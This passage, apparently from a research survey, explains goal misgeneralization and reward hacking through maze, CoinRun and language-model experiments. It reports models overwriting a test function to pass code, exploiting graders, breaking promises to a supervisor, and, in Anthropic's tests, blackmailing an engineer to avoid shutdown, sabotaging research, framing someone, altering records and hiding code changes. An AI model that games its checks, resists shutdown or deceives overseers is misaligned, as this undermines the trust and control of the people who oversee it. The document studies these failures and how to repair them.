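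*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests two existing methods that do this. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels with an estimate of the agent's regret in each. It alternates at random between two kinds of cycle:

1. In about two thirds of cycles, it draws new levels from the training mixture and runs the current agent on them to estimate its regret. The agent doesn't learn from these runs. Levels with high regret go into the store and push out levels with low regret.
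2. In the other third, it draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. The agent trains on them, and the program updates their regret estimates.

Suppose α is 0.1% and the mouse still goes to the corner every time. After 1,000 batches of 256 new levels, PLR has tried 256,000 levels, of which about 256 are distinguishing. The mouse's regret is close to 1 in most of those and close to 0 in the rest. If the program estimates this correctly and keeps all 256, they make up about 6% of the store, over 60 times their share in the mixture. PLR then replays them more than 6% of the time, because it favours levels with high regret. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese, its regret in these levels falls and other levels replace them in the store.

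PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn. The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. In the main experiments, it applied 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimated the agent's regret in the copies and kept those with high regret. The edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many distinguishing levels from one that already existed.

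Both methods raised the share of distinguishing levels during training in almost every setting. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL did best when it had exact regret values, and was then robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run with cheese in the corner.

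These methods trained the agent for the same number of steps as ordinary training, but took roughly twice as long because they needed extra runs to estimate regret. The extra computation doesn't explain their advantage, at least in the dish game, where ordinary training with several times as many steps still did worse when the distinguishing levels were very rare.

The researchers also tried using the same methods to select levels where the agent earned a low return, instead of levels with high regret. With cheese in the corner, for most of the mixtures, about 80% of the stored levels had no path to the cheese, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, as one would expect from the earlier argument against minimizing return.

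### When the regret estimate is wrong

In these small games, a program can calculate the best possible return in each level, and so the exact regret. In most realistic tasks nobody can do this, so the researchers also tried a general estimate of regret, which is the highest return any version of the agent has earned in the level minus the current agent's average return there.

This works acceptably when a single lucky episode can show what return is possible. If a mouse happens to reach the cheese once, the record for that level jumps close to the true maximum. With keys and chests, however, a high return requires several steps to go right. The table uses invented figures to show what can happen.

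| Level | Best possible return | Best so far | Current average | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

In the second level the mouse has never opened more than one chest, because chests are rare and it spends its time on keys. The program has no record of a better result, so it underestimates the regret. It is therefore more likely to replay the first level, and the mouse gets less practice in the kind of level it handles badly.

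The results with keys and chests fit this account. When the methods used the general estimate, they didn't raise the share of distinguishing levels as they did elsewhere, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The researchers think ACCEL's flexibility made it even more susceptible than PLR to the estimate's bias. The edited copies may have added to the problem, because a new copy has no record of earlier episodes and its "best so far" comes only from a few attempts by the current agent.

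The same method succeeded in the same game when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate, not from selecting levels by regret. However, exact solvers are practical only in small games. The researchers suggest improving the estimate by training a second agent to find out what return is possible, or by using a network's predictions of future reward, but they didn't test either approach.

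### Cheese positions that still fail

An average over 256 random mazes can hide a consistent weakness. The researchers therefore made 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different place each time. They ran each agent for 512 steps in every version and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

The maps show that more varied training can correct the agent's goal in some parts of the maze but not others. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, or the method for selecting levels improved, the agents found the cheese in more places. Some agents that did well overall still had blind spots, places where they failed to get the cheese. A mouse with 12 blind spots among the 122 places would lose only about 10% of its average return, and could easily be mistaken for one that had learned the intended goal.

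ACCEL's edits could help explain such gaps. In the main experiments, the edits didn't move the cheese, so every copy of a level had it in the same place as the original. With about 16 originals in a run, the mouse would have practised with the cheese in at most about 16 places away from the corner and would have had to generalize to the others. But the maps cover only one maze and one of the eight seeds for each setting. Maps from the other seeds would show whether the blind spots come from the training method or from chance.

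The researchers also varied where the cheese could go in the distinguishing levels, using square regions of different sizes in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse got low returns on unrestricted test levels for every region size. The regret-based methods still found and replayed the restricted levels, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to find cheese elsewhere in the maze.

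### Variety that nobody planned for

All these experiments started with a known failure, so the researchers knew which kind of variety to add. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with broadened training is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they deploy a system. It is easy to identify a remedy for the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres, and the team that built it suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to copy. It is harder to list all the constant features of training that nobody has noticed. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, when the user wants video calls.

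Selecting levels by regret removes part of this burden but still requires a source of distinguishing levels. With α at 0%, neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL had any to find. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also tests other kinds of edit. When one edit could put the cheese anywhere, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL avoided the failure even at 0%, with both ways of calculating regret. When most edits turned distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones, at the rate set by the training mixture, ACCEL did worse than its main version.

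The successful edits gave the agents the variety missing from the original mixture. A designer had to decide that the cheese could move and that the numbers of keys and chests could change. This is easier than guessing the proxy, because the designer can allow many changes and let the program find the ones that matter.

A system that keeps learning after deployment can get the missing variety from its own failures. Shah and colleagues show this in Tree Gridworld, where an agent gets reward for chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. There is no separate test phase, and the world never resets. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always increases its reward. As it improves, it usually cuts down every tree and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing.

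The agent recovered because a few trees still grew back on bare ground. When the researchers set that regrowth to zero, the agent again cut down every tree and had nothing left to learn from. Continued training can repair a goal only if the system survives the failure that supplies the new examples.

### Learning on new levels without a reward

Broadened training assumes that designers can score the agent in the unusual levels. Armstrong and colleagues dropped that assumption for ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method from the company Aligned AI. Their agent first trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then continued on levels with randomly placed coins, without any information about reward there:

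1. The agent explored 50 of the new levels, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each.
2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
3. A person looked at an image that scored highly under each candidate and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
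4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using ACE's estimate of the coin reward in place of a real one.

The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for the script that moves right. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" version that pursued the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them. It collected the coin in 65.42% of levels.

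Since the ACE agent had practised on the new levels and the standard agent hadn't, some of the gain could come from greater skill there. The extra practice was only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps, so it probably doesn't account for much. A better control would give another agent the same practice but reward it for reaching the right-hand end. The agent's behaviour is more direct evidence that its goal changed. The standard agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin. The ACE agent also jumped straight to a coin near some monsters that had kept the standard agent on the left of the level.

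It is harder to say how complete the repair was. The agent still missed 28.30% of the coins, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often it died and how often it ran past the coin. They also didn't train an agent on randomly placed coins with the true reward, which would have shown what score to expect from one that had fully learned the goal. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it produces its candidates.

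ACE needs less information than broadened training, but it still needs access to the changed levels before the final test, and one of its candidates has to be close to the intended goal. Shah and colleagues discuss a more general version, in which a system keeps every solution that fits its training data and asks a person when those solutions conflict. They warn that the system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the solutions agree. In CoinRun, a person could tell the two candidates apart from a pair of pictures. A task with many plausible goals would require more questions, and some differences might not show up in a picture.

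## Retraining with a repaired reward

More varied training doesn't help when the reward is wrong, as with the flipped Lego block. Researchers can find out whether the levels or the reward caused a failure by training four groups of agents, one for each combination of levels (original or broadened) and reward (original or repaired).

### Four kinds of training run in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues rewarded their CoinRun agents for getting the coin, which was the right reward. Now suppose the designers still want the agent to get the coin, but a programmer mistakenly rewards it for touching the end wall. The agent could learn to run past coins to the end of the level in any of three setups. The table shows what we should expect from retraining in each.

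| Original setup | Repair the reward only | Broaden the levels only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the coin, coin always at the end | Still runs to the end (the reward was already right) | Goes for the coin | Goes for the coin |
| Reward for the wall, coins scattered | Goes for the coin | Still runs to the end (coins were already scattered) | Goes for the coin |
| Reward for the wall, coin always at the end | Still runs to the end | Still runs to the end | Goes for the coin |

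The broadening experiments by Langosco and colleagues support the top row, although the size of the improvement depended on how many coins they moved. The other two rows are predictions. If coins are scattered, an agent that is rewarded for reaching the wall gains nothing by stopping for them. Once the reward is for the coin, the agent loses reward in many levels by running past coins, so training can correct the habit.

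In the bottom row, neither change is enough alone. With a repaired reward and the coin still at the end, running to the end still earns the full reward every time. With scattered coins and the reward still at the wall, running past the coins also earns the full reward every time. A researcher who tried each change separately would see the failure persist in both cases, and might wrongly conclude that neither the reward nor the levels had caused it.

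Language models can fail as in the top row. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose by position even though every reward was correct, so the natural remedy is to shuffle the answers rather than repair the reward.

### Repairs that change no rewards

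A reward repair can fail because the learning algorithm never sees the reward rule. It sees only the numbers that the rule assigns to what the agent does in training. Suppose we start two runs from the same seed, one with the original rule R and one with the repaired rule R′:

1. Both runs start with the same network and the same random choices, so the agents play the same first batch of episodes.
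2. If R and R′ give the same reward at every step of that batch, the algorithm makes the same update to both networks.
3. The two networks are still identical, so they play the same second batch, and so on until training ends.

If R and R′ agree on everything the agent does in training, the two runs therefore produce the same agent. In practice, small variations in hardware arithmetic can make the runs diverge, but the repair still doesn't make a better agent more likely.

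The two rules also have to agree on early episodes, when the agent still plays badly. If an agent sometimes jumped over the coin and hit the wall above it, the wall rule would reward it and the coin rule wouldn't. A few such episodes probably wouldn't change the outcome much, since ordinary training in the grid games often failed even when 1% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. The rule for ending a level also has to stay the same. If levels used to end at the wall and now end at the coin, the agent encounters different situations as well as a different reward.

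This suggests first scoring saved episodes from the whole original run with the new rule, which takes less compute than retraining. If none of the rewards change, the repair can't help without new levels. Broadening the training levels also won't help if the new levels don't distinguish the two goals, as with CoinRun levels that have new background pictures.

The argument also shows that scoring a failure with the training reward is a limited way to diagnose it. If the coin is always at the end, the wall rule and the coin rule can produce exactly the same agent. When we move the coin and the agent runs to the wall, the wall rule gives it a full reward, which suggests specification failure, while the coin rule gives it nothing, which suggests goal misgeneralization. *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that misbehaviour in a test depends on the rewards the agent received in training and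 how it generalized from them, not on how the reward rule would score the test. The score is still useful for showing whether the rule needs fixing before anyone broadens the levels, but it doesn't show whether fixing the rule will be enough.

### When a repair also changes the examples

Real repairs often change more than the reward. Suppose the designers discover the wall reward because an agent ran past a coin in an unusual level. They correct the reward and add similar levels to the training set, and the next agent gets the coin. Because they made both changes at once, they can't tell whether they needed both.

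*Steering RL Training*, a study of the small language model Qwen3-4B, has a less obvious example of this problem. The model wrote code for programming problems and got a reward if the code passed a set of tests. The model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its code, but not that it could define its own run_tests(), which would replace the real one and could pass any code.

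Before training, the model exploited this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run, the model discovered the loophole, usually after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps, and the trained models exploited it about 79% of the time. Models trained without the loophole did so about 0% of the time, but their prompts also didn't mention a test function, so the two groups differed in their situation as well as their reward.

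Another set of runs avoids the problem. The researchers kept the loophole and the prompt but gave no reward for correct code when an answer passed only its own tests. The exploit rate was again about 0%. This is good evidence that the faulty reward caused the behaviour, since the situations were the same and the researchers trained three models per setup, each with a different seed.

They could identify these answers perfectly because they had the full set of correct tests. Designers usually have to rely on something less accurate, and the sums in one failed run show why that matters. Any properly formatted answer earned 0.5 points, and correct code earned another 3. The researchers simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time. An exploiting answer then earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't, for an average of

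0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so the model still did better by exploiting the loophole on problems it couldn't solve. If we ignore honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, the penalty would have to be above 3.33 points instead of 3 to remove this advantage.

The researchers also tried leaving the exploiting answers out of training. This worked less well, and the exploit rate gradually rose to 0.9% even with a perfect detector. Answers that contained correct code but also replaced the test function still earned the full reward, so training continued to reward the habit of overwriting the tests.

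### Learning to exploit from honest answers

A correct reward for the final answer may not be enough if training also reinforces the reasoning behind it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model learned to exploit tests from answers that didn't exploit them:

1. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the code had to treat the wrong test as a special case. An instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so in 28% of its answers.
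2. They kept only honest answers. An automated judge checked these, and the researchers caught two or three more special cases by hand, which left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these answers and the reasoning before them. In one version, the training prompts still contained the instruction to pass the tests. In the other, the researchers removed it.

After training, the model exploited tests less often than before if the instruction stayed in the prompts, but significantly more often if the instruction was removed, even though every training example ended in an honest answer. The new problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the result.

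The reasoning in the examples is a more likely explanation. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Without the instruction, the model was learning to think about passing tests without being asked. Among other models trained on the same examples, GPT-4o exploited tests more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, did so less. But all of them exploited tests more than they did when the instruction stayed in the training prompts.

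One reader objected that the judge might have missed some dishonest answers. The researchers replied that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which didn't need a judge. Other readers suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. The researchers agreed this would be valuable. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit their tests.

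This experiment shows that a fair test of a repaired reward has to keep the prompts the same. It doesn't fit the two-by-two design, though, because the researchers changed neither the reward nor the range of problems.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the faulty reward

Removing an instruction to misbehave can make a model worse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding one can make it better. The model writes an answer to a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, such as lying, and the faulty reward scores it as usual. The training step then treats the answer as a response to a different prompt, which allows or requests the misbehaviour. This is meant to teach the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

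Azarbal and colleagues argue that developers may know about a flaw in a reward without being able to fix it. For example, people tend to rate flattering answers highly, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings without this bias. Relabelling the data can also be expensive.

One experiment trained GPT-4.1-mini on the best of 50 answers, as scored by measures that were easy to game, such as the presence of certain keywords. Ordinary training made the model game these measures more. With the prompt swap, it gamed them less than it had before training, on average across five seeds. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation worked better than one that described the exact trick, so developers may not need to know exactly what the reward gets wrong.

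Their experiment on lying is harder to interpret. A lie detector that caught 70% of lies labelled the data for a reward model, a network that learns to score answers. Honest answers scored 1, lies that the detector caught scored −1, and lies it missed scored 2. A lie with a 70% chance of detection would therefore average 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, much less than the 1 for an honest answer. A model would score higher by lying than by answering honestly only if it found lies that the detector tends to miss.

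The model lied less when trained with the prompt swap than with ordinary training, but Azarbal and colleagues later found another explanation. Their algorithm compares an answer's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and ignores the answer if the two differ too much. Swapping the prompt also changed this comparison, so many answers no longer affected training. Random prompts, or ordinary training with the comparison changed in the same way, worked about as well, so this experiment is poor evidence that the new prompt's content mattered.

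They also tried a detector that caught 95% of lies, which comes close to repairing the reward. With this detector, ordinary training cut the share of deceptive answers from 11.2% to 4.4%. With the prompt swap, the share was 6.0%. That difference is only about one and a half standard errors, but the prompt swap also led to a lower reward for honest answers, at 1.71 compared with 1.90. A reader objected that this is a drawback when developers don't know whether their reward is faulty. Models trained with the prompt swap also followed precise instructions less reliably. In an experiment on flattery, they scored about 55.5 on a test of this skill, compared with 57.6 after ordinary training.

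Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced misbehaviour most when the test prompts encouraged it. This counts against another reader's suggestion that the model might just learn that it can get away with misbehaviour when the prompt encourages it.

### Better learning with the same faulty reward

Other remedies try to make the model learn better. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted Leike and colleagues' AI Safety Gridworlds into text so that language models could play them. Each game has an observed reward, which the model trains on. Some also have a different, hidden reward that measures what the designers want.

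In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want it to take the shortcut. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, but its observed reward comes from crossing arrows, so it can step back and forth over one arrow instead. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed rewards. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Training taught them to take the shortcut and to step back and forth over an arrow.

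| Game | Model size | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three seeds) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | About 22 | Near 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the gap in Absent Supervisor is narrower for the largest model, but these rounded figures put it at about 15 points for both sizes. The 14-billion-parameter runs also stopped before training had fully settled.

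They then tried four standard remedies:

- giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes;
- prompting the model to explore;
- showing it its last 10 steps instead of its last 2;
- rewarding more varied output.

None of these stopped the exploits. The exploration prompt only delayed the short cut, and a stronger reward for variety made the output incoherent.

They attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models settled on an exploit before they found the intended behaviour. But their results suggest that finding it might not have helped. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps of Boat Race without any special training and earned an observed reward of 24.07. The smaller models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth. If their episodes were equally long, a model that discovered laps would have gained almost nothing by switching. In Absent Supervisor,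 the short cut earns more when nobody is watching, however well a model explores.

Training on the hidden reward would be a much better test, and it would be easy to run because the games already calculate that reward. Stepping back and forth earns a hidden reward near zero, so the repair would change the reward for something the models already do.

### Exploit rates after training to reason

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that trains them to reason through problems. They built eight test settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a file that should contain a task is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a simple format check.

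In all four pairs of models, the one with the extra training exploited the tests more often. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170% (a rise from 10% to 27% of attempts, for example, would be a 170% increase). On average, exploit rates rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

The larger increase in coding would make sense if the models had earned rewards for similar exploits in training, which included many coding problems. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether that happened or whether the models learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits, as in the experiment with honest answers. Some of the earlier models also struggled with the more complicated settings, so they may have used exploits less often partly because they were less capable.

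This comparison doesn't belong in any cell of the two-by-two design, because it adds a whole stage of training instead of changing one part of it. To find the cause, researchers would have to repeat that stage with the exploitable rewards repaired, then run the same tests. The table shows where the other language-model experiments fit.

| | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original situations | Questions with the answer always at A; Çağatan and Zhao's text games; ordinary training with the loophole in *Steering RL Training*; ordinary training with the 70% lie detector by Azarbal and colleagues | The exact penalty in *Steering RL Training*; a partial repair with the 95% lie detector by Azarbal and colleagues |
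| Broadened situations | Empty | Empty |

The models trained without the loophole belong somewhere between the two cells on the right, because their prompts changed slightly. Researchers could easily fill either empty cell on a small scale. For example, they could reward a model for passing a few visible tests, on problems so easy that all its passing code is also correct. Switching to a more thorough set of tests would leave every reward unchanged. The repair could affect training only after the researchers added problems where the model writes wrong code that passes the visible tests.

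## Goal tests and retraining on large language models

In CoinRun, researchers know the intended goal, suspect a particular proxy and can build levels where the two require different behaviour. The formal definition in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also takes a true goal and a proxy goal as given. Developers of large language models rarely have a precise description of either.

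Part of the difficulty is that the reward combines many judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model to reproduce good answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for its models. The outcome depends on the weight given to each signal.

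Training also covers many tasks in several stages. Brown and Young note that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of reinforcement learning stages shapes behaviour in new situations. No one has a list of the features that happened to stay constant in training, either. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a major world war as an example, and would like researchers to estimate what fraction of such features lead to goal misgeneralization when they change.

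### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

Shah and colleagues discuss a possible early case in InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When prompted with a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 continued with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of advice, which included switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

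This looks like goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues speculate that nearly all the training questions were innocent, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it does no harm" led to the same behaviour. But OpenAI had told its labellers, the people who compared answers, to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The labellers might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, in which case the feedback itself was flawed.

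A member of the InstructGPT team told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, because some labellers preferred such answers and others didn't. This was a guess, and Shah and colleagues concluded it was still unclear whether the case was goal misgeneralization.

In CoinRun, anyone can use the reward rule to calculate the exact reward for a new episode. Here the rule came from labellers' judgments, so we would have to know how they would have judged a polite refusal of the same request. Suppose 55% of them would have preferred the advice and 45% the refusal. A reward that followed the majority would favour the advice, but it would favour the refusal if one in ten of all labellers switched from advice to refusal.

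The answer also determines how to fix the problem. Adding harmful questions to the training data would help if labellers preferred refusals. If they continued to put helpfulness first, the extra questions would only train the model further to give harmful advice, and OpenAI would have to change the labellers' instructions too.

### Setting the grader against the developer

Researchers can avoid guessing which features coincided in training by testing whether a model pursues the grader's approval, a proxy that almost any reinforcement learning could teach. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. As long as it rewards the right things, a model that pursues its approval behaves just like one that does what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation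 that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, call this pursuit of approval "reward-seeking".

The simplest test would put the conflict in the prompt. In one example, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in its training answered 4. However, a model that recognizes such a prompt as a test may choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training it on invented documents:

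1. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code. A similar number described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

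If the first style is f, the result is

gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, leadership prefers the opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, leadership prefers f).

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The opposing preference is an important control because, without an explicit conflict, a model that writes code in the grader's preferred style could be trying to please its users rather than the grader. In an earlier version, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred that the others agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must support EU law.

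To check the method on models whose goals they had chosen, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified each one's target. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds a version of the model Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had trained in the same way. Its gap changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

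The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition. The last column, calculated from these percentages, shows how many times higher the odds of breaking the promise were when the grader rewarded finishing the task.

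| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward it. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing the results from only one set with those of the original model would have mixed this effect with the model's response to the grader.

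Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader also tended to rise during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. So the model did not simply become more responsive to everything it read. But the trend varied between tests, and all the checkpoints came from a single run, so we can't tell which part of the training produced it. The comparison between the two versions of gpt-oss-120b is closer to a retraining ablation, because it isolates the effect of training a model to cheat. Since the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, we can't infer from their results how the released model behaves.

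Højmark and colleagues doubt that broadened training would remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will earn the full reward in any new situation, unlike a CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin. If the grader is right everywhere in training, adding more varied situations won't distinguish the reward-seeker from a model that does what the developers want. If the grader is sometimes wrong, training favours the reward-seeker.

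### Retraining Claude after the blackmail tests

Anthropic has published an explanation for one failure in its Claude 4 models and used retraining to support it. For *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic tested models from several developers by giving them a goal and putting them in fictional situations where they could achieve it only by doing harm. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. These were deployed models, but at the time Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

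Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- the training that was meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour;
- the behaviour came from other training, such as training for capabilities, that had generalized badly;
- safety training had not covered such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI.

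They think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the blackmail tests it acted as an agent that could send emails. They also found Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests it partly treated the scenario as a story about a different character.

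To test remedies, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of examples. The table shows its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in situations like the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
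| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | – | 19% |

The original model had finished its pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so it couldn't have learned about them from that text.

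The examples in the second row all showed the AI doing the right thing in situations much like the tests, but they reduced misbehaviour by only 7 points. The advice examples were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. They worked well, but only after Claude had rewritten the answers to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The quality of the answers made most of the difference, whether or not the situations were close to the tests.

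Training on situations close to the tests also made the tests less useful for measuring the model's general behaviour, because it lowered the score on the blackmail tests without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The advice examples gave the best overall result in an older version of the audit. In another follow-up, Anthropic reports other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

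Another experiment was closer to the broadened training used in games. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments for training harmlessness and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were no use for the tasks. With these additions, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster during reinforcement learning. The effect was small but significant, which supports the idea that training only on plain chats had been too narrow.

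The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning did not cause the problem, because misbehaviour continued to fall during it, even in a model trained without the new safety data. But in this experiment they used a smaller model and only environments meant to teach harmlessness, which they had expected to help, so capability training could still have contributed. A more direct test would be to train the model with and without the suspected environments, which they describe as a simple example of how Anthropic now investigates such problems.

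### Testing repairs on new benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested repairs for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents couldn't train a model to copy a stronger model's answers, and they never saw the test questions.

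For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (best possible result − original result).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 average 0.34, but their geometric mean is 0.17. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall.

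Chen and colleagues then tested the repaired models in three further ways:

- **A held-out benchmark.** It covered the same mechanism in new material. For hidden instructions, for example, the agents worked with benchmarks of text prompts, and the held-out benchmark had the model use tools. The leading method for each failure beat the original model on all ten.
- **Automated audits.** Using a system called Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented situations, talked to the repaired model for one, three or five turns and scored the repaired model's worst behaviour. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation.
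- **Larger models.** The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

The audits are the most independent of these tests because Chen and colleagues didn't use them to choose anything. They had used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before they ran the audits and the tests on larger models. They also found that improving results on a single benchmark didn't produce a repair that generalized. Similarly, the maze agents needed cheese in a wide range of places before they stopped relying on its location.

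The held-out benchmarks were deliberately kept fairly similar to the originals. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so a repair for one wasn't required to fix the other. The results therefore show that a repair works on new examples of the same problem, but not that it makes a model honest in general.

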